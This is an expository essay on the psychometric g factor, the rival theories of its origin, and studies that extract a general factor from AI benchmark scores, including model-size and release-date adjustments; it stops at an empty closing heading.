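# The g factor, AI capabilities and the intelligence explosion

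## What the g factor is and how it is calculated

The g factor, short for the general factor of intelligence, is a quantity that psychologists calculate from the scores of many people on many mental tests. It summarises one of the most reliable findings in psychology, that people who do better than average on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better than average on seemingly different ones, such as arithmetic or completing visual patterns. A person's IQ, which combines results from several tests, estimates where that person stands on g. Psychologists disagree about what g is. Some regard it as a real property of the mind or brain that affects performance on everything, while others think it is a by-product of the way abilities overlap or develop. The dispute now matters outside psychology because researchers extract similar factors from the benchmark scores of AI models, and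 because some arguments for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI until it far exceeds human ability, treat intelligence as a single quantity.

### Spearman's table

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, which reported experiments on schoolchildren and adults. Its best-known table uses data from 22 boys at a preparatory school who all took music lessons. Spearman had the boys' rankings in four school subjects and in music, and he measured the smallest difference in pitch that each boy could detect.

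For every pair of measures he calculated a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores move together. It is calculated by multiplying together each person's distances from the average on the two measures (x and y), adding up the products for everyone, and dividing by a term for the overall spread: r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²). A correlation of 1 means the two measures put people in exactly the same relative positions, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

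| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. When scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively across the people tested, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. Some of the correlations are odd; for example, musical ability correlated more strongly with Classics than with pitch discrimination. Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", but he postponed discussing what the function might be. His sample was only twenty-two boys, but a century of studies with larger samples has found the same pattern. In modern test batteries the correlations average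 about 0.45 to 0.50 but vary widely. In a Scottish sample that took eleven standard adult subtests, vocabulary and general information correlated at 0.72, whereas repeating strings of digits and assembling objects correlated at only 0.14.

### From correlations to a factor

A factor is an unobserved variable that a statistician introduces to account for correlations among things that can be observed. The simplest model has just one:

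score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test

A test's loading is the strength of its relation to the factor. Suppose that every score, and g itself, has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and that the specific parts of the scores are uncorrelated with g and with one another. Two tests can then correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that g accounts for. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. In Spearman's table, the loadings are 0.96 for Classics and 0.75 for maths, which imply a correlation of 0.72 between them, compared with the observed 0.70.

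As a simplified example, suppose that every pair of tests in a set of four correlates at 0.5. By symmetry all four loadings are equal, and the product of any two must be 0.5, so each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71. The general factor therefore accounts for half the variance of each test and half the variance of the whole battery. The other half is specific to the individual tests. These specific parts partly cancel when a person's four scores are added up, so the total correlates with g at 0.89, compared with 0.71 for each test alone. This is why an IQ score built from many subtests can estimate g well even though no single subtest does.

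Many studies instead use principal component analysis and report the result as if it were the same thing. A principal component is a weighted sum of test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the total variance as possible, whether or not the tests share it. Its eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures, in units where each test contributes 1. For the four tests, the first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 out of a total of 4, or 62.5%. The earlier calculation gave 50% for the same tests, and the extra 12.5 points are specific variance that the component includes. The gap shrinks as tests are added (with sixteen tests correlating at 0.5, the component takes 53%), so it matters most for short batteries. Even four uncorrelated tests would yield a first component with 25% of the variance.

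In batteries of cognitive tests given to people, g is usually estimated to account for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 40 to 60%.

One factor rarely accounts for all the correlations among tests. Spearman found this when he compared two Latin papers with two French ones. After he corrected for measurement error, what the Latin papers had in common correlated with what the French papers had in common at 0.86, short of the 1.00 that a single shared function would produce. Later researchers found many such clusters of related tests and arranged them in a hierarchy. The standard version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has narrow abilities at the bottom and broad ones above them, such as fluid reasoning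 (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (vocabulary and facts already learned) and visual-spatial ability. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and g, at the top, is the factor that accounts for those correlations. Carroll put g there, but Cattell and Horn thought this was a mistake, arguing that different test batteries would yield different g's. Conway and colleagues think highly of the model as a description of how scores vary together, but they object to calling it a theory of how the mind works.

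### The same table without a single cause

The one-factor model reproduces the four-test table exactly. So do other models, and in some of them nothing corresponds to a general ability.

The oldest rival to Spearman's explanation came from Godfrey Thomson (1916), who used dice to attack Spearman's method of proof in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*. If someone throws a handful of dice, then leaves half of them lying and throws the rest again, the two totals correlate at one-half over many repetitions, because half the dice are common to both. Spearman had argued that if a single factor is at work, the columns of the correlation table will be proportional to one another, and he treated near-perfect agreement between columns as evidence for a general factor. Thomson designed ten imaginary tests that drew on 145 dice. Each die counted towards at most five tests, so no die was common to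 all ten. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to simulate a class of 36 boys, and the columns agreed about as closely as Spearman's criterion allows. Thomson concluded that the calculation could not settle whether general ability exists, but he warned readers not to conclude that it was a fiction.

He later developed the dice example into a theory, known as sampling theory. In this theory, the mind contains many independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random portion of them. If there are 1,000 elements and each of our four tests uses 500, any two tests will share about 250, and their correlation will be 250/500 = 0.5. In general, tests that use fractions p and q of the elements correlate at √(pq). The four-test table and its loadings are the same as before, even though no element was designed to enter every test.

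Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman and argues that this model hardly differs from g. He reasons that if any bond can contribute to any test, then each bond is a small piece of general ability, and the formula is Spearman's with √p in place of the loading. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a person's total over all 1,000 elements correlates with each test at 0.71, exactly as g does. But that total is a sum of unrelated parts, and two people can reach the same total with quite different parts, so in this model no single thing makes people clever.

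Sampling theory also has trouble with particular test results. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, reviewed the objections of the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on g. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which ought to share most of their elements, correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and his co-authors then offered an explanation of their own, mutualism, which they borrowed from models of ecosystems. Abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow, as a better memory helps a child to learn strategies and better strategies make memory more efficient. The growth of ability i is

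dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ its growth rate, and Kᵢ the ceiling that it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is the help that it gets from ability j. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus a contribution from everything else.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each, drawing all the ceilings independently. With every M at zero, the final abilities did not correlate. With every M at 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. This is because, under the equation, each ability then settles at a level proportional to its own ceiling plus one-fifth of the sum of all sixteen ceilings, and that sum is the same for all of a person's abilities. The results looked almost the same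 when the researchers removed the mutual help and made the ceilings correlate at 0.5, as a believer in g would.

Unlike the dice, mutualism makes predictions about development, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. g theory does not predict this two-way effect. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested whether the general factor strengthens with age, as it should if abilities become linked by improving one another. In data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, the rise was weak and ended at about age 10, and much or all of it seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took.

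Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. It holds that test items draw on several mental processes. Some belong to one domain, such as verbal or spatial ability, and others to executive attention, the set of processes that keep a goal in mind and shut out distractions. Many kinds of item need executive processes, although no single process enters into all of them. In the formal model, which Conway and colleagues set out, a person has a separate probability of meeting an item's demands in each domain, and the chance of a correct answer is the product of those probabilities. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only within the same domain. Someone with a 90% chance of handling the spatial side of a puzzle and a 50% chance of handling the executive side has a 45% chance of solving it,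 and better spatial skill can't raise that above 50%. Because executive attention limits performance on many different tests, scores on those tests correlate. On this account, g is a consequence of the correlations and has no causal role. The theory's weak point is executive attention, which Conway and his co-authors admit the original version treated as a black box.

### The case for g as a real cause

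In defense of g, Jensen argued that large and varied batteries yield nearly the same g whichever tests they include, as one would expect if all the tests measured one thing. The g factor also predicts school achievement, job performance, income and length of life. These findings count against the idea that g is an accident of test design, but they do less to distinguish g from rival explanations such as Thomson's. Two large enough batteries would each sample most of Thomson's elements and would agree for that reason alone.

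Evidence from the brain looks more promising. In *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016), a reply to Kovacs and Conway, Deary, Cox and Ritchie pointed out that the quality of the brain's white matter, the wiring between regions, has its own general factor. People with healthy connections in one part of the brain tend to have them in others. This factor accounts for about 10% of the variance in g, and adding other brain measures raises this to about 20%, at least in older people. They also doubted that executive attention explains anything, since tests of it correlate so highly with reasoning tests that it may be g under another name.

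That last point seems to me the most damaging to process overlap theory, but the brain evidence supports a single cause less strongly than it first appears to.

Four-fifths of the variance in g is still unexplained. Deary and colleagues hold that g is a single factor psychologically, showing up in performance on every test, but suggest that biologically it may be a composite of many partly unrelated features of the brain. They also agree that neither statistics nor biology can currently decide between Spearman's and Thomson's accounts of g.

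### What g and IQ leave open

All of these calculations start from differences between people. If everyone gained ten points on each of the four tests, every correlation would stay at 0.5 and the loadings would not change, even though everyone would have become better at everything. The correlations also depend on the population. Spearman noted that university students, who have already been selected for ability, differ less from one another and so show lower correlations. A g factor therefore describes how people in a group vary, and claiming that it also describes what goes on inside one person's head requires a further argument. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* identifies this step from group to individual in g theory, which treats g as an ability within the person.

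Measuring a test's g loading does not identify what causes g. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory, attention, brain size and neural efficiency as explanations. Kovacs and Conway note in *What Is IQ?* that there is no consensus on a psychological or neural basis. Brain size, one of the easier candidates to measure, correlates with intelligence at only about 0.4 among adults, according to a figure Tredoux cites.

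An IQ score shows where a person ranks relative to a reference sample. Test makers set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, at 15. A score of 145 is three standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 740 exceeds it. The scale has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. It also has no natural unit, so the step from 100 to 115 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. Scores far above the average have no clear meaning. On a normal curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200. That is several times the number of people alive, so no reference sample could show what such a score means. Jensen hoped for a test of g that used time as its unit, which would have a true zero, but IQ tests still measure people against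 one another.

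## Extracting a general factor from AI benchmark scores

Spearman's calculation needs only a table of scores, so a researcher can replace the schoolboys with AI models and the school subjects with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several thousand exam questions or a list of programming problems. If the scores form a positive manifold, factor analysis will yield an AI general factor. The result depends on the researcher's choice of models, benchmarks, method and number of factors to keep.

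The studies that established this approach date from 2023 and 2024. The AI models they tested are now several generations old, so their numbers are out of date, but researchers still use their methods. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) ran a principal component analysis on 39 models from 2019 to 2025.

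### Choosing the models and the benchmarks

Unlike people who sit a mental test, AI models are often near-copies of one another. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and upload the result under a new name. These near-copies score almost identically on everything, and may inflate the correlations. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, used all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In a follow-up paper, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models and removed 85% as too similar to others, which left 591.

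The benchmarks matter at least as much. Of the 22 tests in the 2023 preprint, 19 were subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers fields from law to virology. Ilić had sensibly dropped the subjects on which too many models did no better than guessing, since guesses are noise, but this left mostly tests from one exam in one format. The tests correlated at 0.84 on average, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. One factor also accounted for 85% of the variance among 88 models on ten language-understanding tasks from another leaderboard.

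For the follow-up, Ilić and Gignac merged many of the MMLU subjects into broader composites, such as health, and added separate benchmarks for arithmetic and common sense. The twelve resulting tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Because they also changed the AI models and the statistical model, the drop from 85% can't be attributed to any one change.

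*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used fewer models but more varied tests. It covered 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a suite that includes summarising news articles, solving maths problems and predicting the next piece of a text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The positive manifold was incomplete, because a few pairs of tasks correlated negatively. For example, models that were better at judging whether film reviews were favourable tended to be slightly worse at questions from the American law school admission test (−0.25).

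### How many factors to keep

Suppose two benchmarks test maths and two test reading. Benchmarks in the same subject correlate at 0.7, and those in different subjects at 0.3. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2.3, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Does the matrix contain one factor or two?

Statisticians have several rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Kaiser's criterion keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component ought to capture more variance than a single test does, and here it keeps two. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and the analyst looks for the point where they level off, which here comes after the second. Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with the eigenvalues of random data that have the same number of test-takers and tests. It keeps the second factor with a thousand models but drops it with 29, because random data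 almost never have a second eigenvalue as high as 1.1 in the larger sample but often do in the smaller one. The Hull method balances a factor model's fit against its complexity, and stops adding factors when the improvement becomes too small.

These rules can disagree. In the 2023 preprint, three rules gave one factor and parallel analysis gave two. Ilić kept one, because the second factor correlated at 0.80 with the first and was the main factor for only one test. In the 2024 study, parallel analysis gave one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly and the final model was more complicated. Neither final model had the number of factors parallel analysis indicated. This is defensible, because parallel analysis can be wrong, but it means the number of factors was partly a matter of judgement.

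### Three abilities or one general factor

Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method and kept three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. They concluded that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic".

This is weaker evidence against a general factor than it sounds, because it depends on a step called rotation. When an analysis keeps more than one factor, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, and the analyst has to pick one. In the four-benchmark example, the unrotated solution has a general factor, on which all four benchmarks load at 0.71, and a smaller factor that separates maths from reading. They account for 50% and 20% of the variance. Most analysts then rotate the factors so that each test loads strongly on one factor and weakly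 on the rest, which makes the factors easier to name. After rotation, the example has a maths factor and a reading factor, each with 35% of the variance, and no general factor. The correlations are the same, but rotation has divided the general factor's variance between the two new factors.

Burnell and colleagues used a rotation method that lets the factors correlate. With such a method, the general variance reappears as a correlation between the rotated factors. In the example, that correlation is 0.43. In the real data, comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22. The finding that capabilities are "not monolithic" is therefore compatible with a general factor above the three abilities, like the one at the top of the hierarchy of human abilities.

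This general factor would be rather odd, however, because it would be almost the same thing as comprehension. Applying Spearman's one-factor model to those three correlations gives loadings of about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The weakest of the three correlations is also uncertain enough that it could be zero.

The evidence for the three factors is weak. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least 0.95, and the RMSEA, which should be no more than about 0.08. Burnell and colleagues got 0.70 and 0.26, and they attributed the poor fit to the small sample. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also produced three factors, but it used the same 29 models. Two of these models, both large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, scored more than three standard deviations above the average on reasoning, while no other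 model scored much above one. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores. I suspect the reasoning factor would look quite different without them.

The study's most useful result may be a trade-off that a single general score would hide. Models with further training in following instructions did better on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50).

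### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a hierarchy borrowed from human psychology, with four broad abilities under a general factor. The calculation returned negative variances, which are impossible. They turned instead to a bifactor model, in which a test can load on the general factor and on a narrower one at the same time:

score on a test = general loading × general factor + group loading × group factor + a part specific to that test

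All twelve tests loaded on the general factor, with an average loading of 0.81. The tests of knowledge and reading also shared a weaker group factor. The model fit acceptably only when three pairs of similar tests were allowed to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The third pair was added only after the fit had been examined, so the model needs testing on new data.

They called their result "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or only achievement. One reason was that the battery had no spatial tests and no good test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Another was how language models learn. Psychologists generally want an intelligence test to pose new problems, because practised answers show what a person has learned. A language model has trained on a vast amount of text, so a high score on law or medicine may be closer to an exam result than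 to an IQ. The researchers also noted that models often fail to transfer a skill to new situations, and make mistakes that people of modest ability would avoid. Factor analysis can't distinguish intelligence from achievement here, since well-taught students would produce a positive manifold too.

### From components to predictions

A general factor would be more useful if it predicted performance on tasks outside the original battery. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to make such predictions using principal components. They collected results on eight benchmarks for 77 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer built in much the same way. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance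 and drew on all the benchmarks. The second emphasised maths and programming, the third mostly programming, and the three together captured about 97%.

Ruan and colleagues then linked computing power, capabilities and performance on new tasks with three equations:

Bᵢₘ ≈ γᵢ · Sₘ

Sₘ ≈ θ_f log(Cₘ) + ν_f

log(Eₘ / (1 − Eₘ)) ≈ β · Sₘ + α

In the first equation, Bᵢₘ is the error rate of model m on benchmark i, and Sₘ contains the model's scores on the three components. The weights γᵢ describe how much each component matters for that benchmark. If the equation holds, a model's three scores are enough to reconstruct its results on all eight benchmarks.

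The second equation relates a model's capabilities to Cₘ, the amount of computation used to train it. Because the equation uses the logarithm of Cₘ, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the model's capabilities. How much it adds (θ_f) and where the line starts (ν_f) differ from one model family f to another, since some developers get more out of their computing power. Within families, the first component followed a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training computation.

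The third equation relates a model's capabilities to its error rate, Eₘ, on a new task. The weights β and the constant α depend on the task but not on the model family. The left-hand side makes the error rate an S-shaped function of the right-hand side. When the right-hand side falls from 4 to 3, the error rate falls only from 98% to 95%, but when it falls from 1 to 0, the error rate falls from 73% to 50%. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly while the underlying capabilities improve steadily. Ruan and colleagues found this pattern on tasks such as unscrambling words, where curves fitted to weak models often predicted when stronger ones would succeed.

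They also tested the method on agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. They used models trained to follow instructions and two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They fitted the third equation to the weaker models, leaving out the best performers (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard). Then they used the equation to predict the excluded models' agent scores from their results on ordinary benchmarks. The predictions were close to the real scores, although the excluded models were well ahead of all the others. Programming skill had a large weight in both predictions.

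Tests on one or two excluded models are weak evidence. Better evidence comes from predictions published in May 2024, which held up reasonably well when checked that September against 20 newer models. However, the agent predictions worked best with two or three components, so the first component alone left out information that mattered for the new tasks.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

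All these methods need a nearly complete table of scores, which is hard to get over a longer period. Nobody learns much from giving a new model a test that its predecessors have already mastered, and early models would score zero on the hardest current ones. Psychologists have a similar problem when different people sit different exams, and they solve it with item response theory. In a common version, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

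P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability and b the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. The slope a describes how sharply the question separates people just below that level from people just above it. Two people who answered entirely different questions can still be compared, provided that other people's answers link the two sets.

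Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks, for which average scores are easier to find than answers to single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, not its computing power, while D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b is its slope. The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. An optimization algorithm adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

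The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the paper gives WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. GPT-4's published score was 87.5%.

The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it compares to an IQ test. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, which would be an advantage over IQ. But the equal steps come from the formula, in which an extra unit of capability always adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds of success. When Ho and colleagues replaced the formula's S-shaped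 curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about as good, so we can't tell from the data which scale has truly equal steps.

The index also can't show whether AI capability has one dimension, because the formula gives every model only one number. Ho and colleagues assumed one dimension for simplicity and admit that this is "of course not the case". A good fit is still some evidence for one dimension, since one number would predict scores badly if the benchmarks had little in common. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. But the fit could also be good if maths and coding were quite separate skills and developers improved both every year. Newer models would then beat older ones at both, and one number would predict most scores while measuring little more than the release date. Epoch AI similarly notes of its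 own benchmark correlations (median 0.73) that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test.

The errors in the predictions are more informative than the overall fit. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to much the same data and found, after the dominant component, a smaller one that separates models strong at coding from models strong at vision and maths. A direct test of whether one dimension is enough would compare the formula with a version that gives each model several numbers. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* builds such a version with four skills, partly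 because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

### Why the published figures can't be compared

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis with rotation | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis, one factor | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | General factor, 66% |
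| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First nearly 80%, three about 97% |

The studies used different tests, but the four figures in the last column would differ even if every study had used the same data, because they measure different things. *ADELE technical blog*, a page about a method for evaluating AI, however, cites Burnell's three factors and Ilić's one as conflicting results, and argues that such studies need a more diverse set of tests.

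In the four-benchmark example, the same six correlations give five different figures for the share of variance explained, depending on the method and on how many factors or components are counted. If an analyst extracts only one factor, it accounts for 43% of the variance. If the analyst extracts two and doesn't rotate them, the general factor accounts for 50%, and the two together account for 70%. The first principal component, which includes specific variance, accounts for 57.5%, and the first two components together account for 85%.

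Ruan and colleagues did not put the raw scores on a common scale, so their percentages also depend on how widely each benchmark's scores vary. A benchmark with twice the standard deviation of another contributes four times as much to the total variance, so the first component tends to give it more weight.

Comparing the AI general factor with human g is also risky. The AI factor often looks stronger, and Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because AI tests are long, with a median of 300 questions, and so contain little random error. Among their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, which is still above the human level. They also acknowledge that their set of tests was narrower than a good IQ test. The range of test-takers matters too, as Spearman saw with his university students. Ruan and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to 180 billion adjustable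 parameters, and some of the smallest did little better than guessing. People whose abilities varied that much would probably also produce a very strong g.

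## Checking what the AI general factor measures

If a set of AI models varies widely in size or release date, its general factor might measure little more than those differences. Researchers have tested this by statistically controlling for each and examining what remains.

### Removing model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and following chains of logic. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. He then subtracted the predicted score from the real one to get a residual, and correlated the residuals across tasks. If two tasks' residuals correlate, models that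 do well for their size on one also tend to do well for their size on the other. The average correlation between residuals was lower, at 0.48.

A simplified calculation shows how a drop that large arises. Suppose two tasks correlate at 0.64, and size accounts for 30% of the variance in each (Kearns's curves accounted for between 12% and 52%). Removing size takes 0.30 away from the correlation and leaves 70% of each task's variance, so the new correlation is (0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.49. That is about as high as the average correlation in a human test battery. It would be close to zero if size fully explained the original correlation.

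Kearns goes further, arguing that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In his factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and parameter count accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In the statistical model he prefers, which explicitly includes size, no single factor dominates, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

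But Kearns's preferred model also rescales the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve. When he rescaled the scores and left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. His method also lets the factors correlate, so a general factor could still exist above them.

Another of his results is evidence that the factor reflects more than model size. He left out one task at a time and predicted how the best models would do on it. On all 19 tasks, the models' other scores gave better predictions than size alone.

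Adjusting for model size is awkward because developers make models bigger to make them more capable. If larger models have more of some general ability, the adjustment also removes some of the variation in that ability.

### Removing release date

Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. The data, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026, covered 96 model configurations (a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test paid professional work or tasks that an agent completes in many steps. Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals.

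The first factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are compatible with no change. The result also depends on what counts as a model, since the fall was 24.1 points when Zhu counted each model once, whatever its settings.

Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret, because adjusting for date removes real progress. If a single ability determined every AI model's scores and all companies improved it at the same steady rate, newer models would beat older ones on every benchmark, and the general factor would account for all the differences in scores. After the adjustment, no differences between models would remain and the factor would vanish, even though the ability was real. The same would happen if models had twelve unrelated abilities and companies improved all of them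 at the same rate, so the adjusted figure can't be used to distinguish the two cases. It measures only whether a model that beats its contemporaries on one benchmark also tends to beat them on others.

Zhu then left out one of the four work-related benchmarks and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Release date and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variance in the missing scores. A plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77%, so it contains a good deal of information beyond release date and scale. Three factors did slightly better, at 81%. They kept this advantage with linear methods, which add up weighted scores. The average did better with tree methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, but these methods were less accurate overall.

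The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so a single index seems to miss some structure, and that structure isn't specific to economic work. Zhu's rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one, and the four work-related benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, but only 11% of the variance in the missing scores when Zhu used it alone. This is likely because rotation can spread general performance over several factors. The share of variance in a rotated first factor is therefore a poor guide to how well one number can predict scores, which casts doubt on the headline percentages.

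### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer grouped models by release period and ran a separate principal component analysis on each group to look for change over time. He used MMLU, two maths tests and a programming test. The first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the last four, released from September 2024 onwards. He connects the decline with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

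Four models are far too few to show this. If four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still capture about 60% of the variance on average by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too little data for a statistical conclusion. A decline could also occur because the leading models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by late 2024, and scores that barely differ can't correlate strongly. When Krakauer added models to a single growing set in order of release, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

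His larger analysis is more informative. It adds GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and covers 19 models. After he removed the time trend from each of the five benchmarks, all ten correlations remained positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. The sample is small, but the general factor is still clearly present.

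Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others, which makes the average correlation about −0.25 whatever the benchmarks measure. Krakauer takes the negative correlations as a sign of specialised abilities beyond the general one, but the pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of specialisation. Competition maths still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

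### One ability or many investments

None of these adjustments identifies a cause. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

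In the contingent world, a general factor would appear for the same reason that a rich school may have both a better orchestra and a better football team than a poor one. The school can pay for both, even though practising the violin doesn't improve anyone's football. Unlike mutualism or Thomson's sampling theory, this explanation doesn't require any connection between the abilities themselves.

Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI finds a hint of the contingent one in its smaller second component, which it named "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Those Claude models were relatively strong at agent work and weaker at vision and advanced maths, which matched Anthropic's apparent priorities. If improving one ability improved all the others, a company's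 priorities should not produce this pattern. The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI says, because the component was only borderline significant. A purely deep world is also an extreme case, and a mixture of general ability and deliberate specialisation would fit the data as well.

A direct test would be to train a model on one kind of task and measure the effect on others. Epoch AI suggests that outsiders could look for an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and see whether it correlates with the rest. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. The result matters because, if the general factor is contingent, capabilities could still improve across the board, but only while developers kept paying for each improvement.

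### How uneven models can share one factor

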